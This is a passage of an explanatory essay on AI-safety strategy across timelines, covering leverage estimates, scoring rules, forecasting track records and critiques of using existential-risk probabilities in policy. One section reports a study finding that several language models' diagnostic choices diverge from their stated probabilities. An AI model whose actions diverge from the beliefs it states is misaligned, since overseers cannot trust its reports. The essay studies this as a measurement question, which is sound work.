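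People have argued about the probabilities of early and late arrival for much longer than about which would give their work more influence. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, Daniel Kokotajlo, posting as kokotajlod (2020), asked whether he should favour plans for an early arrival, leaving aside how likely it was. He suspected that fewer people would have worked on AI safety by then, so each would matter more, but he was very unsure. People who have since thought a lot about the question still give opposite answers.

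### The case for early scenarios

Ryan Greenblatt bases his case for focusing on short timelines partly on how likely he thinks they are. In a comment on Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, he put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development at 25% within 2.5 years and 50% within 5 years. He admitted that the arguments for these figures aren't clear-cut.

He also thinks early scenarios have more leverage. One reason is that they are neglected, as Kokotajlo had suggested. Another is that they are easier to plan for, because less will have changed. Someone preparing for AI in 2028 can guess which companies will build it and roughly how it will work, but someone preparing for AI in 2045 might be wrong even about which country will build it. Greenblatt adds that people think more concretely about things that are close, which protects them from some biases. He also considers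 early scenarios riskier, and thinks most interventions do more good where the risk is higher.

His last argument is that work for early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work for late arrival transfers less well. This is the 2 in the board's table. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage, disagree with Greenblatt about a lot but partly agree here. They point out that research for short timelines builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems later.

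Oscar Delaney makes a related argument from option value in *What timelines to act on*. People who prepare for transformative AI to arrive early can change their plans if it arrives late, but people who prepare for a late arrival can't get the lost years back if it arrives early. Suppose 100 people work on AI safety, and transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2030 or the end of 2040. If they all prepare for 2030 from the start of 2027, and switch to preparing for 2040 only when 2030 has passed, the early scenario gets 400 person-years of work and the late one still gets 1,000.

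That works only for tasks that people can postpone. A treaty that takes 12 years to negotiate won't be ready by 2040 if the diplomats start in 2031, however many of them there are. Delaney calls such constraints serial dependencies, and gives international agreements as a possible example. Movements that grow exponentially have a similar problem, since most of their growth comes in the last few years. He also mentions career capital, the skills and contacts that make someone more effective later. Many people in AI safety are still junior, so they will have much more influence if transformative AI arrives in 15 years than if it arrives in 3.

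Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to do little damage if AI comes late. A commenter doubted this. He thought Anthropic and other companies tell themselves that AI could come soon, so they had better get to the frontier and do the right thing, and then they advance the frontier. If he is right, people who act on a short timeline can make it shorter. Someone else replied that AI companies exist to build AGI and would do so whatever their reasons. The response was that people still choose to work for these companies or fund them.

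The objection applies most strongly to joining or funding a company that builds frontier models, and much less to work such as writing an emergency plan for a government. In the board's example, the testing might help the company release models sooner and so do 2 units of harm in the late scenario instead of 2 units of good. Its expected value would then be 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, well below the China programme's 3.8.

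Ord worries about less visible harms. If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2035, people who compromised their values to please whoever ran the leading companies in 2026 may have done it for nothing, because others could be in charge by then. He also advises against statements that will make the field look discredited if many years pass without a transformation.

### Does more risk mean more leverage?

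Delaney gives one argument about risk for preparing for early arrival and another for preparing for late arrival. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may think that most of the danger comes from AI arriving unusually early, so she should prepare for that. But someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may expect humanity to survive only if AI arrives late, so she should prepare for late arrival, where her work has a chance of succeeding.

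A simple model shows how both can be right. Suppose a project always halves the odds of an AI takeover like the one in Carlsmith's report:

| Risk of takeover without the project | Risk with the project | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 98% | 96.1% | 1.9 |

If the risk is 50% after an early arrival and 5% after a late one, the project reduces the risk by about seven times as much in the early scenario. If the risks are instead 98% and 50%, it reduces the risk by almost nine times as much in the late scenario. Two people can therefore agree that an early arrival is more dangerous and still disagree about which scenario to work on. Greenblatt says his own argument is sensitive to his views on risk.

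Nobody knows whether real projects halve the odds of takeover. A project might remove one route to takeover, which could help about equally at every level of risk. But an author who writes "early scenarios are riskier, so work on them" should say roughly how risky she thinks early and late scenarios are.

### Forethought's estimate

Taylor and MacAskill think most arguments about leverage leave out how good the future would be without an AI takeover. They measure value on a scale where 0 is the future after a takeover and 1 is the best future humanity could achieve. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% and the future without takeover is worth 0.2 on average, the expected value of the future is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

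A project can help in two ways. One that raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 70% to 72% adds 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 to the expected value. One that raises the value of the future without takeover from 0.2 to 0.21, perhaps by making an AI-assisted coup less likely, adds 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. The benefit of raising either factor is proportional to the other, so preventing takeover matters more when people would use the future well afterwards.

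They compare three scenarios, in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the first, a leading American company probably does this in a world much like today's. By 2035 China has a substantial chance of being ahead, and by 2045 China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

For each scenario, Taylor and MacAskill separately estimated the value of the future without takeover. They assumed that nearly all of this value comes from the chance of a near-best future, and that reaching one requires four things to go well. Each percentage assumes that the things in the rows above it have gone well:

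| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
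| People think their values through well and can bargain with those who disagree | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

For the first row, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else in the 2027 scenario, and a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it does. She gives the US an 85% chance of gaining it, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. The risk is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.85 × 22%, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding these outcomes. By 2035, she thinks a US coup would be less likely, because takeoff (the period of rapid improvement after AI takes over its own development) would be slower and institutions better prepared. But China's chance of a decisive advantage rises to 30%, which cancels most of that improvement.

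By Taylor's estimates, the future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one (0.27 / 0.21), and by MacAskill's, 1.55 times as much (0.068 / 0.044). Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.55 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario.

MacAskill's estimates for 2027 are only about a fifth of Taylor's, mostly because he thinks very few people may have good enough values. This hardly affects the comparison, which depends on the ratio between scenarios, so an author can be far too pessimistic about the future in general and still rank the scenarios correctly.

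Taylor's published product of 0.14 for 2045 seems to be wrong, because her four figures multiply to 0.157 and rounding can't explain the difference. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the note, also gives 0.14. Using 0.157 doesn't change her ranking, but it makes the 2035 future about 1.75 times as valuable as the 2045 one, instead of the published 1.93 times.

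The last two rows are the weakest part of the estimate. From the first two rows alone, Taylor would have rated the 2035 future only 4% more valuable than the 2027 one, and MacAskill 6%. The rest of the advantage comes from their views about people's values and how well people will think those values through. Taylor calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure of the last row. If Taylor had written 65% and 58% for 2027 instead of 57% and 50%, she would have ranked 2027 above 2035.

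Before they did the exercise, they expected the future to be more valuable in longer-timeline worlds, because an early arrival seemed so chaotic. Afterwards they were much less sure, mainly because they hadn't fully appreciated how much a later arrival would help China. They say they could easily have rated the short-timeline future higher with a slightly different model or on a different day. They consider the conceptual point more important than the numbers.

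Even the claim that a later arrival means a slower takeoff is disputed. Taylor and MacAskill expect it because AI can probably automate software improvements, which are fast, before it automates chip production, which is slow. But a participant in an earlier discussion thought that a fast takeoff becomes more likely the longer AI takes, because more computing power would be available to exploit a new idea, and AI could improve very suddenly once somebody had it. If so, institutions might get less warning in 2035 than in 2027.

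A reader who accepts 1.29 still has to include the probabilities, which Taylor and MacAskill deliberately left out. The table shows how much a project would have to cut the risk in the 2027 scenario to match a cut of 1 percentage point in the 2035 one:

| Probability of the 2027 scenario | Probability of the 2035 scenario | Cut needed in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 5.2 points |
| 25% | 25% | 1.3 points |
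| 50% | 20% | 0.5 points |

The required cut varies by a factor of ten, so for most people the probabilities will matter more than the difference between 1.29 and 1.54.

The amount of risk a project could remove in each scenario is also uncertain. If transformative AI arrives later, people have more time to build up resources. Taylor and MacAskill say the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and that if this continued from 2027 to 2035, the community would have two to six times the resources it had at the start. The growth rate is based partly on an estimate of how many members joined between 2015 and 2020, which is weak evidence about growth in the 2030s. Governments and other donors would also have had longer to act, so there might be less risk left to remove.

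In the 2020 discussion *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, one writer questioned whether waiting brings an advantage in knowledge. People learn more about AI as it gets closer. But if it is already close, they know a lot about it today, and if it is far away, they may need years to reach the same level of knowledge. The writer thought the two effects roughly cancelled out.

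For work on making the future better if humanity avoids takeover, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend focusing on scenarios where transformative AI arrives late, such as in 2045. They think humanity is more likely to avoid takeover if it has longer to prepare, so this work is more likely to matter in those scenarios. They are unsure whether the future would be easier to improve by then. Better understanding would help, but the AI safety community would probably have less influence over the companies or governments in charge.

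A higher chance of survival after late arrival is only a limited reason to favor work on that scenario. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% in the early scenario, it can be at most 100/70, or about 1.43, times as high in the late one. Someone who thinks the early scenario is twice as likely should still prefer to work on it, unless she can also improve the future more after a late arrival than after an early one.

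### What one person, a funder and a whole field should do

Delaney thinks the arguments for shorter timelines are a bit stronger and suggests acting on "30th percentile timelines", the date by which someone thinks transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving. He calls this very simplistic, and says that people should specialise differently even if they have the same credences. Someone who already works at a leading AI company should focus more on a very early arrival, and a high-school student on a later one.

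The choice also depends on the kind of work. Delaney thinks governance work inside AI companies can be useful on very short timelines, and that US policy work matters on nearly all timelines. For short timelines, Taylor and MacAskill recommend detailed plans based on existing safety techniques. For longer ones, they suggest outreach to students and support for politicians in junior offices, who need time to rise. They also think an AI safety community in China would be more valuable if transformative AI comes late, partly because the community would probably take a long time to build.

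Taylor and MacAskill think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on an early arrival, and funders on something closer to 2035. If AI research is fully automated in 2027, they doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety before then, because new projects need time to start and new researchers need training. They expect skilled people to be the main shortage. In a slower scenario, funders might be able to pay for research by AI systems that people can still control, running as many copies as they can afford.

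The choice also depends on how good a person's options are. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview by Robert Wiblin, Ord says that the chance of AI arriving first might take a fifth, or even half, off the expected value of a project that needs five years. If the project would otherwise have 10 times the impact of a quick one, it would still be worth at least five times as much. The factor of 10 is harder to defend than the discount, since people are often too hopeful about their own long projects. But Ord's example is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. He says more than 10,000 people have joined, and estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

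Ord thinks some people avoid such projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI made years of work useless. That feeling wouldn't show that they were wrong to start the project. Someone who turns down a project with an 80% chance of being in time and many times the impact of the alternative may avoid some regret, but should expect to do less good.

Ord wants the field as a whole to prepare for every plausible arrival date, though no one person has to prepare for all of them. The town in his volcano example needs an evacuation plan, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, in case there is time to finish them.

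The best choice for one person depends on what everyone else is doing. Suppose the early scenario has a 30% probability and the late one 70%, but work on the early scenario has three times the leverage. The weights are 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for early and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for late. If each of 100 people makes this calculation alone, they will all work on the early scenario. But if quadrupling the number of people working on a scenario only doubles the good they do, the best split is 62 people on early and 38 on late. If 85 of the 100 are already preparing for an early arrival, the next person would do nearly twice as much good by preparing for a late one.

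Nobody seems to know how work is actually split between early and late arrival. In *Propose a debate topic* (2026), Ord proposed that effective altruists give too little weight to longer timelines, and described their hedge against an early arrival as "more of a full-on bet". Two months later, in *Broad Timelines*, he was less sure, because the full range of work was hard to know. A commenter there took the opposite view, arguing that the field puts too much effort into solving alignment and not enough into slowing AI down, and that research on other problems rarely explains how anyone would solve them if AI came soon.

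They could both be right, since people in a field can talk constantly about early arrival while doing work that would take ten years to become useful. Delaney suggests analysing how much of the safety community's effort goes to each timeline. A funder would learn more from a count of people and grants, sorted by the year each project is supposed to become useful, than from another argument about whether the field is hedging.

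### How precise does a timeline need to be?

Greenblatt thinks moderate differences in timelines usually matter little. In his view, a median of 15 years instead of 6 wouldn't change strategy much, but a 50% chance of full automation within three years instead of 20% should change it substantially. He advises people to worry less about settling disagreements over timelines, and to argue hard for a very early date only when its probability looks large, for example above 25% within two years.

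Two people can both give a 20% chance of transformative AI within three years even if one has a median of 6 years and the other 15. Because their forecasts differ mainly in the later years, they should mostly agree about what to do in the next three. But if each thinks the chance of arrival is the same every year until it happens, a 6-year median implies a 29% chance within three years and a 15-year median only 13%. Since the same median can go with different near-term probabilities, an author who publishes a median should also give her probability for the next three years.

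Even with those constant yearly chances, both people would often choose the same project. A project that takes five years would keep 56% of its value with the 6-year median and 79% with the 15-year median. To match work with an immediate effect, it would have to be 1.8 times as valuable with the 6-year median and 1.3 times as valuable with the 15-year median. If it is ten times as valuable, both people should start it. They disagree only if it is between 1.3 and 1.8 times as valuable.

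In 2022 Miles Brundage, then working on AI policy at OpenAI, argued more broadly that forecasts had already served much of their purpose by persuading people to take AGI this century seriously. He thought most of the remaining work, such as assessing the risks of current systems or getting competent people into government, was worth doing on any reasonable timeline. He accepted that timelines of one year and 100 years would call for different actions. But he and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022, and he said this confidence hadn't helped them prepare that much. They still had to study each system once it existed and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts.

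Brundage's experience is better evidence about preparing for a known advance than about choosing what to fund. A commenter pointed out that a technology that takes 30 years to have an effect is less than half as important to someone whose median for AGI is 20 years. How much to spend on a very expensive project could also depend on the probability of AGI within ten years. Brundage replied that if he rewrote the post, he would probably mention expensive projects as a prominent counterexample.

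Holly Elmore has even less patience with timeline debates. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most capable models. She thinks the danger has been clear for at least two years and that a good intervention shouldn't depend on every new forecast. She has seen people abandon promising projects that might peak in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turn out worse. They were treating a median as a deadline, as with Ord's book.

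Elmore advises choosing something that works on many timelines, as she believes campaigning for a pause does. That is sensible if such an option exists and is about as good as the others, but a graduate with a place on a two-year course still has to decide whether to take it. Someone who disagreed with Elmore said that forecasts with empirical support had helped get governments to pay attention to AGI. She answered that forecasts also cause panic and lead people to quibble over dates. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* offers another reason to keep discussing timelines, the suspicion that disagreements about AI risk and policy are still mostly about timing.

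TsviBT, who gave his median as around 2075, objected to Greenblatt's claim with an example from his own field. He wants funders to support reprogenetics, technology that would let parents have more intelligent children, who might grow up to solve AI safety problems that people today can't. Funders have told him several times that AGI is coming too soon for this to matter. He guessed that, if they were coherent, they might mean a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years, and said it would make a big difference if the right figure were 40%.

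He is clearly right about a project that pays off after 20 years and is worthless if AGI comes first. At the funders' figure, the project keeps 10% of its value, so it would have to be ten times as valuable as work with an immediate effect to match it. At the lower figure, it keeps 60% and would have to be only 1.7 times as valuable. Whether more intelligent people would make AI safer is a separate question, and another commenter worried that they might just build AGI faster.

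The board with two projects can work out how precise its forecast has to be. If p is the probability of an early arrival, the testing does 10p + 2(1 − p) units of good and the China programme does p + 5(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 25%. If the board's estimate were 60%, it could fund the testing without seeking a better forecast. At its actual estimate of 30%, a better forecast might change its choice. But if the right figure were 20%, choosing the testing would lose only 0.6 units of expected good, so the board shouldn't pay much for a better forecast.

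## Testing the numbers, and whether they can support public policy

In a few years the board can check whether its adviser's numbers were good, if she attached them to claims with dates. To grade them, the board needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a score.

### Two ways to grade a forecast

The Brier score, as before, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If the baker says 70% and the metro station opens in time, she scores

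(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

If it stays shut, she scores 0.7² = 0.49. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The baker scores

ln(0.7) = −0.36

if the station opens and ln(0.3) = −1.20 if it doesn't. Here the best possible score is zero.

Under both rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by writing the probability she believes. Suppose the baker believes 70% but writes 90% to sound decisive. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25, and her expected logarithmic score from −0.61 to −0.76. A rule that used the absolute difference instead of its square would reward her for exaggerating, because her expected score would be 0.30 if she wrote 100% and 0.42 if she wrote 70%, and lower is better.

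The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If an event happens, the Brier score is almost the same for someone who gave it 1% (0.98) as for someone who gave it 0.1% (0.998). Their logarithmic scores are further apart, at −4.6 and −6.9. Anyone who gave it 0% gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and no later forecasts can raise their average.

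Raw forecasting scores are hard to interpret. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began reporting results on ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasters, on a scale where always guessing 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters scored 80.3% on questions from prediction markets, while the best AI scored 75.8%. By August, the institute had found that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the test, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Good Judgment sells human forecasts, and de Neufville has been working with an AI forecasting company.

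### Scoring a recommendation through its claims

Scoring rules apply to claims, so they can't be used to grade advice such as "the foundation should pay for the posts". Judging advice by its outcome isn't a good substitute. The grant for an unproven research idea was worth making at a 10% chance of success, so the advice to make it was good even though the grant would fail nine times out of ten.

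The factual claims under the recommendation are easier to grade. The adviser now gives 56% to her main claim, that at the end of 2032 at least 50 more people will be working full time on AI safety in China than if the foundation keeps its money. That is a long time to wait, and nobody will see the world in which the foundation kept its money. She can therefore add some indicators, nearer events that somebody will be able to check, and write down in advance how each would change her mind:

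| Indicator | Her credence in it | Main claim if it happens | Main claim if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, the universities have filled at least 30 posts | 80% | 65% | 20% |
| At the end of 2030, at least four-fifths of the people they hired still work on AI safety | 70% | 68% | 28% |
| By the end of 2030, fewer than ten people have entered the field from similar universities that got no money | 60% | 66% | 41% |

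The last row partly makes up for the missing comparison. If many people enter the field from universities that got nothing, the programme probably changed less than she hoped. Each row's weighted average must also equal her present 56%, as 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 20% does.

People tend to leave out the last two columns. Without them, an adviser who recommended filling posts early can decide in 2028, if the posts are still empty, that this was never very important. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the major predictions of a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027, and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, so readers can check the grades as well as the predictions.

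An estimate of how much a measure changes an outcome is harder to score than a forecast of the outcome. A randomised trial can test such an estimate, as with the novices in the virus laboratory, but nobody can run one on a treaty. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute is trying another approach, testing AI forecasters in Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Its researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see that decision's effect. A forecaster that predicts these effects well might still be bad at judging programmes in Beijing, but failure in the game would give a funder a reason to doubt its estimates.

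### What forecasters got right and wrong

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, the median AI expert said 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) to argue that such estimates are worthless for policy. They point out that the 75th percentile of the experts' estimates is at least 100 times the 25th percentile of the superforecasters'.

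Nobody can score those answers yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had put on what AI went on to do:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
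| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a logarithmic score of −2.5, and the superforecasters' 2.3% has a score of −3.8. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

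Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the medians didn't beat the rule that the current trend will continue.

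Experts have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a set of hard programming problems, and the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. This makes the example less dramatic, but it is still consistent with the tournament results.

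Forecasters who already expected fast progress have a more mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on most AI benchmarks. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and they thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem, when about 0.6% did. A forecaster at Planned Obsolescence who answered the same survey found that they had overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue.

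Some forecasts were much too high. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 2025. None did. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year, which Astral Codex Ten lists among the cases where they underestimated AI. By Brier score, where lower is better, the overestimate was the smaller error. A 60% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.36, and a 5% forecast of something that does happen scores 0.90.

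### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

*AI 2027* was a scenario, so it had few probabilities to score. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead compares the speed of events with the speed in the story, and puts progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the expected pace. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and had AI take over its own development between the start and the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the pace, that becomes

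21 / 0.65 = 32 months, and 33 / 0.65 = 51 months

or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 65% figure involved some judgement. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the group considers less central, so it averaged over categories. The mean of the individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was almost exactly as fast as the group's model had implied, but only two-thirds as fast as the line on its published graph, which contained an error. The grade for how much AI speeds up research was low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point. The AI Futures Project told a reader that a study published after the scenario suggested AI had been less help in early 2025 than the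 group had thought.

None of this is improper, and the group published enough for readers to redo the calculation. But anyone grading their own work faces choices like these after seeing the results, which is a good reason to fix the method beforehand. For 2026 the group named its indicators in advance, including $55 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company. It also helped to set up a public survey, which it announced in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

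Grading one year of predictions may resolve little of the uncertainty. The group lengthened its timelines over 2025 and expected to keep revising them in 2026. It guessed that even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to be very sure whether AI would start to take over its own development in 2027.

### What a good record says about the far future

Short-run accuracy has not so far shown whose long-run estimates to trust, though the XPT's organisers had hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected very capable machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later.

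Part of the explanation is that people can agree on test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose timelines are short, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure real progress, so next year's benchmark results won't settle their disagreement.

The experts did beat the superforecasters on all four AI results. They gave the Olympiad outcome 3.7 times as much probability (8.6/2.3), and multiplying the ratios for all four results gives 65 to 1. A reader who had been undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress would then be about 98% confident in the experts' view. But this calculation treats the results as independent, and one surprise about language models could easily have produced all four. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is at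 most 3.7 to 1, and the reader should be at most 79% confident.

A forecaster's view about AI progress is only part of her estimate of the risk. Suppose a superforecaster got her 0.38% from a 90% chance that very powerful AI exists by 2100 and a 0.42% chance that it then kills everyone. If fast progress makes her certain of the first part, her total rises only to 0.42%. For it to rise much further, she would have to raise the second probability, perhaps because faster progress leaves people less time to prepare.

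Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to build "conditional trees", which connect near-term events to long-run risk from AI. In a related study, a group of worried experts who gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 worked with a group of sceptics who gave 0.12% to find events before 2030 that would change their minds. They expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about 1 percentage point.

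An indicator can settle an argument only if the two sides predict different results for it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes a good dated question about the longest software task that AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Experts said 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3, so the result will hardly show which group to listen to. The XPT has a more useful question, whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

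The XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, for outcomes too far off to wait for. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works where there is little evidence to find, because people can score well by repeating the last published median. Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. After titotal and other readers complained, the institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its launch post for the expert panel, because a question that asked for this kind of prediction had caused confusion.

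### Whether people act on what they say

Nobody has to wait until 2100 to compare a credence with what its holder does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed such a test for large language models, and it has two conditions. One is that once we know the stated belief, the action should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

P(outcome | stated belief, action) = P(outcome | stated belief)

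Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 bills a 60% chance of becoming law, and bets her own money that ten of them will pass. Twelve of the 20 pass, so she looks perfectly calibrated. But eight of the ten she bet on pass, and only four of the other ten. She knew more about the bills than her forecasts showed, and the forecasts don't explain which ones she chose to bet on.

The other condition is that as the stated probability of an illness rises, a doctor should become more inclined to choose whatever is better for patients who have it. Neither condition assumes anything about how much she minds a missed illness compared with a false alarm. Her choices don't have to be perfectly consistent either, as long as her evidence affects them only by changing how likely she thinks the illness is.

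Yamin and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on four diagnostic tasks. They gave each model descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or decline to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choice contained some information that its stated probability did not. Adding the choice to the probability cut the error in predicting the illness by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% or 6% for the other three models. Choices clearly moved with beliefs in nine of the combinations and clearly moved the wrong way in one.

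Yamin and colleagues say that passing means only that the test did not disprove the stated belief. A clever enough liar could pass, and so could an honest person with a ridiculous belief, as long as she acted on it.

People who publish credences about AI could take a similar test, with some care. Checking the condition about outcomes requires known outcomes, though near-term ones are enough, and the condition suits cases where the action can't affect the result. If the adviser's favourite programmes succeed more often than her percentages suggest, for example, that may be because the foundation funded them.

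The condition about choices can be checked without outcome data. The funders who told TsviBT that AGI would come too soon for reprogenetics to matter should be about as reluctant to pay for other work that takes 20 years. If they fund the slow projects they like and reject the rest, their timelines aren't determining their decisions. The test works best on close decisions, because a project that is ten times better than the alternative can still be the better choice after a large change in timelines.

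### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on estimates of existential risk without evidence to support them. They accept such estimates as an academic exercise and think they may help companies and other private decision-makers. They write that if two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody would change a law before asking for the evidence, and that people who forecast extinction should have to provide evidence too.

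One possible basis for a probability estimate is past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts. Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented, but Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, could still compare it with failed negotiations or countries leaving treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that how well past cases fit is a matter of degree. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

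When there are no past cases to estimate a probability from, a theory can sometimes be used instead. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how the frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and no comparable theory covers either.

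That leaves judgement as the basis for the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons XPT participants gave for their judgements and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

A forecaster who can't show a method might still point to her record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard it is to detect errors on unlikely events this way. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. To be 95% sure that F would have the better score, we would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. We would need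 so many because F and G differ only on the roughly one event in a hundred with a probability below 1%, and even there the difference in expected score is tiny.

Those numbers are so large largely because F and G forecast different events, so luck with the events obscures the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule, or roughly 1,000 if every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%. Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. If someone correctly gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events, there is less than a 5% chance that none of them will happen. Overestimates of small risks can therefore be detected, as long as there are hundreds of small risks to ask about. But nobody can show that skill at estimating those risks carries over to extinction by AI, which is again the problem of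 past cases.

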